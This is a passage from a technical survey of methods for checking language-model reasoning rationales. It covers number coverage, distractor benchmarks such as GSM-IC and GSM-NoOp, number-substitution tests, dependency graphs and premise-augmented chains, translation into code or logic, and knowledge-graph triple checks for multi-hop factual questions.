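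A rationale can also pass by luck when two quantities in the question have the same value. In one question from *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023), Jeanne wants to go on three rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets, and she already has 5 tickets. If a rationale left out one of the 4-ticket rides, its coverage would still be complete, because the other 4 would match. The program can avoid this by counting the two 4s separately and checking how many of the four quantities the calculations use.

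*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes a subtler case, using artificial problems and an exact checker that tracks each quantity by name. One problem defined a quantity as 7 more than "Owl's Organs", but the model added 7 to "Owl's Cells". Both Owl quantities were 0, so the answer was correct, and a program that matched only values would have missed the error.

### Why coverage should not always be complete

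The question about Leah contains only the numbers that its solution needs. Many questions also contain distractors, numbers or facts that the solution doesn't need. A good rationale can ignore them, so its coverage may be incomplete.

Shi and colleagues built a benchmark called GSM-IC to study the effect of distractors. They took 100 fairly easy problems from GSM8K and added one irrelevant sentence to each. By varying its topic, the people it mentioned and the size of its number, they produced 58,052 questions. In one, Maria's soap costs 8 dollars a bar and each bar lasts two months. The added sentence is that her neighbor buys shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. The question is how much Maria will spend on soap in a year. The correct calculation is in the first row below, followed by three that an OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, produced under different prompts:

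| Calculations | Coverage of 2, 8 and 10 | Operands traced, with 12 months allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 12 / 2 = 48 | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| 8 × 12 = 96 | 3/3 | 2/2 |
| 8 × 10 = 80; 80 × 12 = 960 | 2/3 | 4/4 |
| 2 × 12 = 24; 8 × 24 = 192 | 2/3 | 4/4 |

The only rationale with full coverage is wrong. It repeats the whole question, including the 10, before any calculation. The rationale that reaches 960 would also get full coverage if the program counted the "2." in that rationale's numbered list as the two months.

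A better measure counts only the numbers that the solution needs, and only if the rationale calculates with them. Here those numbers are 2 and 8. The correct calculation then scores 2/2, while the ones ending in 96 and 960 each score 1/2. The last calculation, whose only mistake is multiplying by 2 instead of dividing, still scores 2/2. This measure requires knowing which numbers the solution needs, which is possible for a benchmark with reference solutions but not from an ordinary user's question alone.

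In a 2023 test, code-davinci-002 with a chain-of-thought prompt solved 95% of the original problems but only 72.4% of a sample of 4,000 versions with distractors. It got every sampled version right for only 6% of the problems, partly because the sample had about 40 versions of each. A model that got each version right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 40 right for only about 13% of problems.

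The topic of the added sentence affected accuracy more than the size of its number. Accuracy was 63.1% when the sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 80.7% when it wasn't. It was 70.2% when the sentence's number was similar in size to the problem's numbers and 74.6% when it was outside that range. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised overall accuracy to 77.8%.

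The best-known results on distractors come from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024), which turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with replaceable names and numbers and generated 50 versions of each. Its GSM-NoOp variant adds a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Their rationales use every number in the question, and every operand has a source, while the correct solution leaves out the 5.

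Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% for GPT-4o, from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview, and from 80.7% to 18.0% for Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as evidence that the models match patterns from their training data rather than reason formally.

Another of their examples shows why percentages are hard to trace. Liam buys school supplies for 291 dollars, and the question includes the detail that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview mistakenly multiplied every price by 0.90 and answered 261.90. A strict program would flag the 0.90 because it doesn't appear in the question, but it would also flag correct discount calculations. A program that accepts 0.90 as derived from 10% would miss the mistake.

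### Distractors in newer models

Whether newer models still fail depends partly on what counts as irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reran the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its GSM-NoOp questions, so Opus wrote new distractors for 945 questions. On all 945, accuracy dropped much as it had in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the distractors to be truly irrelevant. With those, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from no drop.

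In one rejected distractor, a review confirmed that three of a basketball player's baskets were 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers. That could change his points total, so adjusting for it is hardly a careless mistake. The kiwi question is less clear, but the post argues that people rarely mention that some fruit is small unless they want it left out.

The post makes a good case that much of the original drop came from ambiguous questions, but it is weaker evidence that current models are no longer misled by distractors. Because a model did the filtering, it may have removed distractors that were irrelevant but good at fooling models. It was also hard to judge which distractors to keep. GPT-5.5 kept 12% and a second model kept 36%, and the two agreed only modestly on which ones.

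Other recent work still finds that irrelevant details affect models, mostly ones that are no longer the strongest. *BanglaMATH* (2025) added one to four irrelevant details to Bangla school problems and found that they changed the reasoning of both Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, often leading to wrong conclusions. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated artificial problems with a controlled number of distractors, which affected both the path models took through a problem and the accuracy of their arithmetic. Training on problems with strong distractors helped, even on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

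The type of distractor matters when comparing such results. *DAGGER* (2026) builds distractors from the problem's material, for example by stating how many of the same objects somebody else has. In Leah's problem, the distractor might be "Leah's cousin has 20 chocolates." A model can't exclude that sentence as off topic, as it could a sentence about somebody's shoe size.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) separates the effect of a distractor's number from that of its wording. Qu and Gomes rebuilt GSM-NoOp and, for each distractor, wrote a neutral clause of similar length containing the same number. In 346 pairs, Llama-3.3-70B solved the question with the neutral clause but failed the one with the distractor. Since the number was the same in both, the wording must have caused the failure. By swapping internal activations between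 the two versions, Qu and Gomes located the problem at the stage where the model plans which operations to perform, before it fills in the numbers. This helps explain why tests of provenance miss such mistakes, since the numbers do come from the question even though the model misuses them.

Their method also suggests a test for benchmarks that have the same question with and without the distractor. They looked for the first number in the rationale that appears only in the version with the distractor, and treated the sentence containing it as the point where the model engages with the distractor. To score the rationale, a tester should also check whether that number is used as an operand, because a rationale can mention the distractor and handle it correctly, as in "the five small kiwis still count." *Lost in the Noise* (2026) measured attention inside models and found that attention to distractors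 was much higher when models got simple arithmetic wrong than when they got it right. Most users can't measure attention, and the finding doesn't show that it caused the mistakes.

### Changing a number and running the model again

In the substitution test, an evaluator changes a number in the question, runs the model again and checks whether the rationale changes to match. Coverage and provenance can't test this because they compare one rationale with one question.

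Suppose Leah and her sister eat 36 chocolates instead of 35. The rationale should keep its first step and then compute 74 - 36 = 38. If the model still writes 74 - 35 = 39, its rationale doesn't use the new number, perhaps because the model memorized the original problem. If it writes 74 - 36 = 38 but gives 39 as the answer, only the rationale reflects the change.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* uses a version of this test to distinguish memorization from reasoning. It changes one number slightly, and also paraphrases the question. A model that reasons should change its answer when the number changes but not when the question is paraphrased. Benchmark builders use similar changes to make memorized answers useless. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes rewording competition problems, changing their values and names, and adding distractors.

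The changed question must still make sense, so Leah and her sister can't eat 80 chocolates if they have only 74. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote such conditions into their templates, for example to keep the answers whole numbers. Running the unchanged question several times also makes the test easier to interpret, because a model's rationale can vary between runs even when the input is the same.

The new numbers should also be about as large as the old ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that changing numbers lowered accuracy more than changing names did. With both changed, Google's Gemma2-9b fell from 87% on the original 100 questions to 79.1%, while GPT-4o fell only from 95% to 94.9%. Długosz and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 open models, using a statistical method that accounts for differences in question difficulty, and found a significant change in only eight. They also found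 that the new questions tended to contain larger numbers. When they accounted for this, the change was no longer significant in half of those eight. Some of the apparent failure to adapt to new numbers was therefore probably difficulty with larger numbers.

Substitution can settle some cases that tracing can't. If Shawn gets three toys from each parent instead of two, the correct calculation changes from 2 × 2 = 4 to 2 × 3 = 6, so the 2 that stays is the number of parents and the 2 that changes is the number of toys. In the server room question, changing "Thursday" to "Friday" should turn the 4 into a 5, which would confirm that the 4 was the number of days.

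The test can't detect wording that is wrong in the same way each time. A rationale about Patricia's hair could adapt to every new number and still be about hair. But the test can reveal that a model relies on a distractor, even if the tester has no reference solution and knows only which number should be irrelevant. If six of Oliver's kiwis are small instead of five, the total should still be 190, but a model that subtracts the small ones will change its answer from 185 to 184.

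## Arithmetic: does each step follow from earlier ones?

Coverage and provenance show whether a rationale's numbers come from the question, but they show little about the order of its steps. Testing coherence also requires knowing which step supplied each input and whether that step came before the step that uses it, both of which a dependency graph records.

### Drawing the graph

The graph has one node for each step. An arrow runs to a step from whatever supplies one of its inputs, which can be a fact in the question or another step. The good rationale for Leah's chocolates has these arrows:

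| Step | Content | Arrows from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leah had 32, her sister had 42 | the question |
| 2 | 32 + 42 = 74 | step 1 |
| 3 | 74 - 35 = 39 | step 2 (for 74) and the question (for 35) |

A rationale passes the order check if every input has an arrow and every arrow starts at the question or an earlier step. If an arrow starts at a later step, the steps are in the wrong order, as when 74 - 35 = 39 comes before 32 + 42 = 74. An input with no arrow, like the 6 in 45 - 6 = 39, has no source.

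An arrow runs from a step to any step that uses it, whichever comes first in the text. Park (2026), in *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments*, proposes a way to map the proofs in mathematical papers and notes that the order of presentation can differ from the order of dependence. For example, a calculation in an appendix may support a theorem in the main text. This can also happen in a short rationale, such as "They had 74 - 35 = 39 left, because 32 + 42 = 74." The sentence is clear, but if its two halves count as separate steps, the arrow from the sum runs backward and the rationale fails the check. A tester who wants to accept such explanations needs a rule for them, such as treating the whole sentence as one step.

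Park also separates premises that a step needs jointly from alternative derivations of the same result. The subtraction needs both 74 and 35. But a rationale might also include a second derivation, which supposes that the sisters ate all of Leah's 32 and 3 of her sister's, leaving 42 - 3 = 39. Only one of the two derivations has to hold. If the graph merged their inputs into one list, a mistake about the 3 would seem to undermine the answer, even though 74 - 35 still supports it.

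*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) links each step to a minimal set of earlier steps from which, together with the question, it can be derived. It excludes links from later steps because a model writes from left to right and can only take earlier text as input. But a model can still write a result before the step that justifies it. In this kind of graph, that result would lack an adequate set of premises, and the tester would also have to search the later steps to find out whether the missing premise appears there or not at all.

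The graph also shows which steps are off-path, Liu and colleagues' term for steps that no chain of arrows connects to the answer. If the step with the ten extra chocolates were added to the good rationale, it would be off-path but still coherent. How much a model relied on earlier text when writing off-path steps was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether its answer was right.

### When the question's numbers become available

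The result of the order check depends on whether a rationale can use the question's numbers without restating them first. Wang and colleagues' version with shuffled numbers opens with 32 + 42 = 74, goes on to 74 - 35 = 39, and only then mentions what the sisters ate. It would fail the check if restating were required.

| Operand | Rationale must state it first | Question's numbers available from the start |
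|---|---|---|
| 32 in 32 + 42 | fails | passes |
| 42 in 32 + 42 | fails | passes |
| 74 in 74 - 35 | passes | passes |
| 35 in 74 - 35 | fails | passes |

Three of the four operands fail the strict rule, but all four pass the looser one, even though Wang and colleagues shuffled the rationale to make it incoherent.

The strict rule is closer to their definition but awkward to apply. Even in the good rationale, 35 first appears in the sentence that subtracts it. If each step is a sentence, the rule has to allow numbers that appear earlier in the same sentence, or the good rationale fails too.

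Recent methods use the looser rule. Mukherjee and colleagues treat the question as Step 0, and in their instructions for annotating premises they include general mathematical principles in that step. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) gives a model a list of the known facts and lets any step draw on them. The model must also rate its confidence in each link from 0 to 1 and leave out links below 0.3, so whether a step seems to have a source can depend on that cutoff.

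The looser rule makes the order check weak on short problems, because only calculated numbers can be out of order. Leah's problem has just one calculated number that a later step uses, the 74, so a check of what the numbers stand for has to catch most of the errors.

### Why numbers need roles

Wang and colleagues' version with shuffled wording, in which the sisters eat 32 chocolates, keeps the numbers in order, so it passes the order check even under the strict rule.

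The check misses the fault because it treats every 32 as the same input. Park's framework stores the context along with each formula, so that two identical formulas can be separate nodes. For word problems, it is enough to label each number with its role:

| Role | Correct value | Shuffled numbers | Shuffled wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leah had | 32 | 74 | 74 |
| Her sister had | 42 | 32 | 35 |
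| Total | 74 | 39 | 39 |
| Eaten | 35 | 35 | 32 |
| Left | 39 | 42 | 42 |

Comparing the values detects the errors in both versions. The one with shuffled numbers gets one of the five roles right, and the one with shuffled wording gets none. The comparison also works without a reference solution, because the question gives the values for three of the roles (what Leah had, what her sister had and what they ate). On those three, the versions score 1/3 and 0/3. The comparison would also flag a rationale that swaps the two sisters' numbers.

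A tester can also run the order check on roles instead of numbers. The number left depends on the total and the number eaten, and the total depends on what each sister had. The version with shuffled wording gives the number left before the total it depends on, so it fails this check. The version with shuffled numbers has the roles in the right order but the wrong values, which the role check misses, so the tester needs both checks.

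In *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a small Llama model fills in the table by extracting the known quantities from a question, with their values and units. It captured the full set for 95.2% of questions, so about one question in twenty would start with a faulty table. Each step then has to refer to a quantity by name, and a program redoes the calculation and checks the units.

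A step can pass all of these checks and still use the wrong quantity, such as the initial velocity instead of the final one. Zi and colleagues call this "Valid Math, Wrong Variable". Checking units helps when a step uses a velocity in place of a mass, but it can't catch a mix-up in Leah's problem, where all five quantities are numbers of chocolates.

To catch such mistakes, Zi and colleagues trained another model on 140,000 correct steps and 140,000 altered ones. The alterations swapped in a different formula or a different quantity with the same unit, and a solver recalculated the result so the step would still pass the program's checks. On *ProcessBench*, the trained model had an average F1 score of 68.8 alone and 74.2 combined with the program. F1 balances accuracy on faulty and sound solutions. The best existing model in their comparison scored 73.5, so the combination improved on it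 only slightly. The benchmark covers mistakes of every kind, so the score doesn't measure how many swapped quantities the method catches.

### Deleting a step

Deleting 32 + 42 = 74 from the good rationale removes the subtraction's premise, although the subtraction itself is still correct. On the graph, 74 becomes an input without an arrow, so the order check fails.

A test that checks only whether the step can be derived may miss the gap. This is a difficulty for any definition based on the smallest sufficient set of earlier steps, such as those of Liu and colleagues and Mukherjee and colleagues. In a word problem, the question alone is sufficient if the checker solves the rest of the problem itself. The smallest set would then be empty for every step, and the graph would have no arrows between steps.

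Both teams avoid this by restricting how far an inference can reach. Liu and colleagues require a step to be "locally derivable", and Mukherjee and colleagues prompt a model to identify the steps that the next one "directly relies on". That model still has to determine what counts as direct. In arithmetic, a more precise rule is to check the source of each operand. A rationale with 32 + 42 - 35 = 39 on one line passes because the question supplies all three numbers, but one with only 74 - 35 = 39 fails because 74 is neither in the question nor calculated in an earlier step.

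### Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains

Mukherjee and colleagues call a rationale with such links a premise-augmented reasoning chain, and tested whether the links help models find mistakes. Their method has three stages:

1. A language model reads the question, the steps so far and the next step. It then lists the steps that the next one directly relies on.
2. The model checks each step twice. It looks for calculation mistakes with only that step in view, and then judges whether the step follows from the question and its premises, which it has to assume are correct.
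3. A program follows the arrows. If a step passed both checks but has a faulty premise, the program labels it an accumulation error.

In the rationale where 32 + 42 = 73 is followed by 73 - 35 = 38, the addition fails the calculation check. The subtraction passes both checks and gets the accumulation label only because an arrow leads to it from the addition.

Llama 3.1 8B wrote solutions to math problems from GSM8K, MATH, Orca-Math and MetaMathQA. The final dataset, PERL, has 607 solutions, of which 203 reached the right answer, 214 reached a wrong one, and 190 were correct until GPT-4o planted a mistake and adjusted the later steps to match. OpenAI's o1-preview labeled the premises and errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and found problems with 4 of the premise labels and 5 of the error labels. Of the faulty steps in PERL, 764 contain a new mistake and 741 are accumulation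 errors, so a test that stops at the first mistake would leave a large share of faulty steps unlabeled.

Models were good at finding premises. GPT-4o found 94.4% of them on GSM8K and 89.8% on MATH. It also listed some wrong ones, as only 85.9% of the premises it gave on GSM8K and 69.4% on MATH were right. Mukherjee and colleagues consider missing premises the more serious problem, because a step with an extra premise can still be verified. However, if the extra premise is a faulty step, the program will label a sound step as an accumulation error in the third stage.

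They also asked the model about each pair of steps separately, which requires far more calls on a long rationale. On correct GSM8K solutions, this raised the share of premises that GPT-4o found from 93.7% to 99.0%, but lowered the share of its listed premises that were right from 89.4% to 75.3%. The model tended to include indirect premises. In Leah's problem, this would mean linking the step that states 32 and 42 directly to the final subtraction, which uses neither number.

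With premises, the larger models labeled steps more accurately on all four collections, by about 4 to 17 percentage points on average. The smallest Llama model did worse on MATH, where its accuracy fell from 60.2% to 54.9%. The results for GSM8K solutions with wrong answers show where the gains came from:

| Model | What it saw | Sound steps | Fresh errors | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
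| Llama 3.1 70B | all earlier steps | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o | all earlier steps | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

By far the largest improvement was in accumulation errors. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the gains to a shorter context with fewer distractions, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect. Models given all the earlier steps had to choose among the labels in a single prompt and identify accumulation errors themselves. Models given premises answered two narrower questions, and a program assigned the accumulation label. Some of the gain probably comes from splitting up the task this way.

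The method also raised more false alarms. In the table, Llama 3.1 70B's false positive rate rose from about 3% to 11%. On MATH solutions with correct answers, its accuracy fell from 96.2% to 77.9%, while GPT-4o's fell from 98.6% to 91.8%. If most of the rationales being evaluated are sound, the extra false alarms could outnumber the extra mistakes found.

Better premises would not have helped much. GPT-4o's average accuracy on GSM8K was 79.8% with its own premises and 78.7% with those from the annotations, so most of the remaining mistakes seem to come from judging the steps. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. *When the Chain Breaks* uses almost the same prompt with GPT-5, but limits the search for premises to verifiable steps.

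### Translating steps into code or logic

If a rationale is in a formal language, a program can check the order of its steps. In *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026), a model translates each step into a line that names its premises and, where possible, contains a calculation. A program redoes the calculations and rejects any line with a premise that is not a fact from the question, a permitted assumption or an earlier claim. A language model judges only what the program can't, such as whether a conclusion in words follows from its premises.

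The translation can hide faults. If a rationale never derives the 74, the translator might add the missing line, and the program would then find no error. The translator might also leave out a condition of the problem because the rationale violates it. To address this second risk, Zhong and colleagues have a model extract the question's facts and conditions before any model translates the rationale.

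The measure of success was the final answer after up to five rounds of checking and repair. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, a Qwen reasoning model solved 25 without the system, 27 with it, and 26 with a version that had no separate extraction step. Differences of one or two problems are too small to support much of a conclusion, and final answers don't show how often the checker was right about a step.

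*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) translates rationales into Prolog, a logic programming language, and tests whether each claim has to be true given the earlier ones. If a claim doesn't have to be true, the solver can produce a counterexample. In the example with the deleted step, if the translation includes the rule that the total is what the two sisters had together, 39 follows from the question's numbers and the step passes. If the translation omits that rule, the solver could produce a counterexample in which the total is 50 and 15 were left. A pass therefore shows that the step is valid, but not that the rationale supplied its inputs.

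Cui and colleagues translate each rationale into Prolog twice, separately, and compare the two versions to tell bad reasoning from bad translation. Initially, 20.1% of cases failed because of translation errors, and after three rounds of feedback almost none did. But these were mainly syntax errors. A program with correct syntax can still misstate the step, and both translations may misstate it in the same way. The system scored an F1 of 70.7 at detecting flawed rationales in a set of 240 that people had checked, covering mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. That was the best result in the comparison, but it is far from reliable enough to use without review.

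Feng and colleagues' search for missing premises can also fill a gap that a coherence test should report. When a step doesn't follow, their model proposes premises, and the system keeps those that are consistent with what is already established. To replace the deleted step, the model could propose that the sisters had 74 chocolates in total. A consistent premise may also be unsupported. In the rationale that ends in 45 - 6 = 39, the premise that the sisters gave away 6 chocolates is consistent with the question, but nothing supports it. A tester who uses such a system should therefore inspect the premises it adds as well as its verdicts.

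Code has a similar limitation, because a program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem. Zi and colleagues compared their method with ordinary Python on 100 MATH problems that needed more than four steps. Python executed flawed reasoning without raising an error in 21% of cases, and their method reduced this to 5%.

Another approach is to have the model state the premises of each step. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), the model first reasons freely and then lists its inferences. Each entry gives the premises, the rule and a single conclusion in the notation of Lean 4, a proof-checking language. The order of the list is easy to check because each entry states its premises. However, the model writes the list as a summary after it reasons, so the list can be coherent even if the reasoning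 was not.

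## Factual questions: checking entities and relations

In a factual question, the bridging objects are entities such as people, places and films, and a tester has to check how the rationale relates them. The tester can draw the rationale as a graph, with an arrow from one entity to another for each step. Lee and Hockenmaier apply their four criteria to such a graph. Groundedness means the query contains the entities the rationale needs from it. Validity means each arrow has the right relation, coherence means the arrows come in the right order, and utility means each arrow also appears in the reference solution. Lee and Hockenmaier caution that this may not work for tasks without an obvious graph, such as commonsense reasoning.

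### Turning sentences into triples

Each arrow is a triple, made up of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Dambar Shah, parent of, Krishna Shah). Knowledge graphs, which are large databases of facts such as Freebase and Wikidata, use the same format. To turn a rationale into triples, a tester:

1. finds the entities in the question and the rationale, including dates and quantities if a relation leads to them;
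2. gives each entity one name, by merging aliases such as "USA" and "United States" and replacing pronouns with names;
3. links each entity to its entry in a knowledge graph, if it has one;
4. writes each claim as a triple.

Naming is easy to get wrong. Everyone in the rationale about Dambar Shah's grandchild has the surname Shah, so a program that shortens names to surnames would merge three people into one. Names the model itself has shortened are also a problem. Jacovi and colleagues used a model to replace pronouns with names before searching Wikipedia for evidence. In one case they later examined, the search found nothing useful because the step still contained "Brown" instead of "Jaylen Brown".

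Linking names to identifiers can distinguish two people with the same name. *DTKG* (2025), a system for answering multi-hop questions, extracts the main entity from the question, looks up its Wikidata identifier and explores relations up to three hops from there. An evaluator can start the same way and then follow only the relations that the rationale claims.

The good rationale about Dambar Shah shows what can complicate the last step. In full, it also gives the years in which Dambar and Krishna died, so its two sentences contain four triples, and the answer needs only two of them. Its second sentence calls Rudra the child of Krishna. Storing this as (Krishna, parent of, Rudra) lets both family facts use the same relation, but a program that put the names in the wrong order would turn the son into the father. *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) has a checklist that rejects a triple if it is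 false, unsupported, vague or ambiguous, if it points in the wrong direction, or if its two entities don't make a clear pair under the relation.

### Checking the start, the links and the path

A grandchild is a child of a child, so the rationale needs this path:

$$\text{Dambar Shah} \xrightarrow{\text{parent of}} x \xrightarrow{\text{parent of}} \text{answer}$$

The tester can then make three checks:

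- Start: the first triple includes an entity from the question.
- Links: every later triple shares an entity with the question or an earlier triple.
- Path: the relations that lead from the question's entity to the answer add up to what the question asks for. A path may follow an arrow backward, from child to parent.

Here are the results for the versions that Wang and colleagues wrote:

| Version | Triples, in order | Start | Links | Whom the path leads to |
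|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | (Dambar, parent of, Krishna), (Krishna, parent of, Rudra) | passes | pass | Dambar's grandchild |
| Substituted names | (Metis, parent of, David), (David, parent of, Randall) | fails | pass | Metis Amando's grandchild |
| Changed relations | (Dambar, has husband, Krishna), (Krishna, has brother, Rudra) | passes | pass | Dambar's brother-in-law |
| Gorkha Kingdom | (Dambar, king of, Gorkha), (Gorkha, founded by, Dravya), (Dravya, parent of, Rudra) | passes | pass | a child of the kingdom's founder |
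| Shuffled entities | (Krishna, parent of, Rudra), (Krishna, parent of, Dambar) | fails | pass | Dambar's sibling |
| Shuffled wording | (Krishna, parent of, Dambar), (Krishna, parent of, Rudra) | passes | pass | Dambar's sibling |

The triples connect in every version, so a test of those links alone would find no fault. Five of the six versions also end with the same answer, Rudra Shah, so checking the answer would not tell those five apart.

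The version with substituted names has the right relations but never mentions Dambar Shah. The version with changed relations keeps all three Shahs, but its goal is to find a brother-in-law. The Gorkha version has a connected path from the right person to the right answer, but the relations along it are wrong. Its last triple also conflicts with the good rationale, in which Rudra's father is Krishna, so the triple is either false or about a different Rudra Shah.

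The two shuffled versions contain the same two triples in opposite order, and both make Rudra a sibling of Dambar. Wang and colleagues wrote them to destroy coherence, but the wrong relation is the more serious fault, and reordering the triples would not fix it. Swapping the two sentences of the good rationale would make the start check fail, though the path would still lead to a grandchild. To accept this harmless change, a tester can let the start check pass if any triple includes Dambar.

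Whether a path is right depends on the question. *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of finding Justin Bieber's brother by going from Justin up to his father, Jeremy, and then down to Jeremy's son Jaxon. The shuffled versions also go up and then down, which is right for finding a sibling but wrong for finding a grandchild. The path also needs conditions that the arrows don't show, because without them it could lead to a sister or back to Justin himself.

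### Rationales with branches

Some sound rationales combine independent facts rather than forming a single chain. Another of Wang and colleagues' questions is whether Theodor Haecker or Harry Vaughan Watkins lived longer. In the rationale, Haecker died at 65 and Watkins at 69, so Watkins lived longer. As triples, these facts are (Haecker, age at death, 65) and (Watkins, age at death, 69). Neither depends on the other, so they can come in either order, but the conclusion depends on both.

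A test that requires each triple to start where the last one ended would flag this rationale, because the second triple starts with Watkins instead of 65. The links check above accepts it, because Watkins is in the question. The tester should then check that each person has a branch and that both branches lead to the same kind of value. Wang and colleagues' bad version fails the second check. It says that Haecker wrote an essay on Kierkegaard in 1913 and that Watkins played his last rugby international for Wales in 1906, then answers Haecker. Both facts could pass a fact check, but neither is an age at death.

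Branches can also have several hops. For example, a rationale about whether two films' directors come from the same country has to link each film to its director and each director to a nationality before comparing the nationalities.

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong et al., 2026) is a benchmark of 967 four-step questions with planned graph shapes, built partly from Wikidata triples. One question asks which political party in the home country of *Candida*'s author was founded as many years before 1968 as there are ways to choose a committee of 3 from 7 people. One branch goes from *Candida* to Bernard Shaw and then to Ireland, and the other calculates that there are 35 possible committees. The last step combines these results to find the party founded in 1933, Fine Gael. The benchmark includes the correct answer to each step, so a tester can look for Shaw, Ireland and 35 in a rationale.

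Gu and colleagues mostly used these answers to test models on one step at a time. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-5.4 got 93% to 96% of the first three steps right but only 80% of the last. When models answered without reasoning first, they got the last step wrong 28.3% of the time on average when given the correct earlier answers, and 33.0% of the time when using their own. Most of the errors therefore came from the last step itself, since mistakes carried forward added less than five percentage points. But these are answers to separate questions, and a model that knows every step may still skip one when it writes a rationale.

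### Using a knowledge graph as the reference

Nguyen and colleagues automated the checks using facts from Freebase. They prompted six models to answer in numbered steps, and a program looked for the triple that best matched each step. The score for a match was

$$\frac{\tau + \epsilon_h + \epsilon_t}{3}$$

where $\tau$ measures how similar the triple and the step are in meaning, and $\epsilon_h$ and $\epsilon_t$ measure how closely the triple's head and tail match names in the step. If any step scored below 0.7, the rationale had a factual error. Otherwise, the program checked that each triple started where the last one ended, and finally that the answer was correct. Nguyen and colleagues call a rationale that passes "faithful", but this only means that it agrees with the graph.

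Checking the path can reveal a missing step even when the answer is right. One question asks for the currency of the country that once used the Brazilian cruzado. The model wrote that the cruzado was the currency of Brazil from 1986 to 1989, then that Brazil was the country that used it, and correctly answered with the Brazilian real. Both steps match the same triple, and no step states that Brazil now uses the real.

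On the Complex WebQuestions dataset, GPT-3.5, the strongest model, scored 49.9 for its answers and 37.1 for its reasoning. With the basic prompt, the gap between the two scores averaged 15.8 points across the six models on this dataset and 16.4 on a second one, GrailQA. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models often reach right answers through wrong reasoning.

Errors in the test account for some of that gap. When two people checked 100 of GPT-3.5's responses to Complex WebQuestions, they found that the program had recognized only 84% of the sound rationales, although 95% of those it passed were sound. A rough correction for both kinds of error would raise GPT-3.5's reasoning score to about 42 and reduce its gap from 13 points to 8. No such check exists for GrailQA, where GPT-3.5's reasoning score was only 4.2, so low that errors in matching steps to triples may be partly responsible.

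Nguyen and colleagues also report that the gap grows with model size, but their results support this only on GrailQA. With the basic prompt, GPT-3.5 had the second-smallest gap of the six models on Complex WebQuestions. On GrailQA, reasoning scores were close to zero for every model, so the gap grew mainly because larger models gave more right answers.

Some individual verdicts are also doubtful:

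- A model wrote that Helen Keller died in Connecticut. The graph says Easton, which is a town in Connecticut, but the match scored only 0.57, so the program recorded a factual error.
- A question asked where Rihanna was raised. The reference path uses her place of birth, and the program matched the model's statement that she was raised in Barbados to a triple about her nationality. These are three different relations.

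The method assumes that each step contains one triple and that the graph is complete, but the graph was far from complete. To keep it small, Nguyen and colleagues combined only the parts of Freebase that the reference queries for the questions had returned. A true statement from another route to the answer might therefore have had no matching triple.

### Using text as the reference

Jacovi and colleagues checked facts against Wikipedia paragraphs instead. The main part of their dataset, REVEAL, has 1,002 answers to 704 questions, with 3,360 steps in total. The answers come from three models from 2022 and 2023. Annotators labeled each step's relevance and whether it introduced a fact, drew an inference or did both. For facts, they judged whether up to three Wikipedia paragraphs fully supported, partly supported, contradicted or did not support the step. For inferences, they judged whether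 the step followed from the question and the earlier steps. Agreement between annotators was only moderate.

Facts were a much bigger problem than inferences. The paragraphs fully supported only 43.8% of the factual steps, while 87.5% of the inferences were correct. 77.3% of the answers had at least one step without full support, and only 18.5% had a wrong inference.

However, an unsupported step can still be true. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 unsupported steps and found that 21 were true. For 13 of these, the search had returned relevant paragraphs, but the reader also needed outside knowledge, such as which teams play in Spain's La Liga. For another six, the search had returned irrelevant paragraphs. A tester who counted every unsupported step as an error would have been wrong about half the time in this sample.

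We can learn little from REVEAL about how to test relevance, because 98.6% of its steps are relevant and only about 47 are not. All the language models that Jacovi and colleagues tried as checkers labeled every step as relevant, so they were almost always right but found none of the irrelevant steps. The checkers were better at judging support (best F1 score 88.4) than inferences (77.6). Annotators also disagreed about relevance in 23% of the 52 inferences where their agreement was low.

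*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) combines triples with text. While the model is still writing, the system checks that each step corresponds to one triple supported by the passages supplied with the question. A verifier model first looks for steps that repeat earlier ones or lead away from the path, then checks the facts and the logic, and finally the answer. One of its error types, "premature attribution", is a jump to an entity without the link in between. In the Dambar Shah example, this would be a step that goes straight to Krishna's son without establishing that Krishna is Dambar's son.

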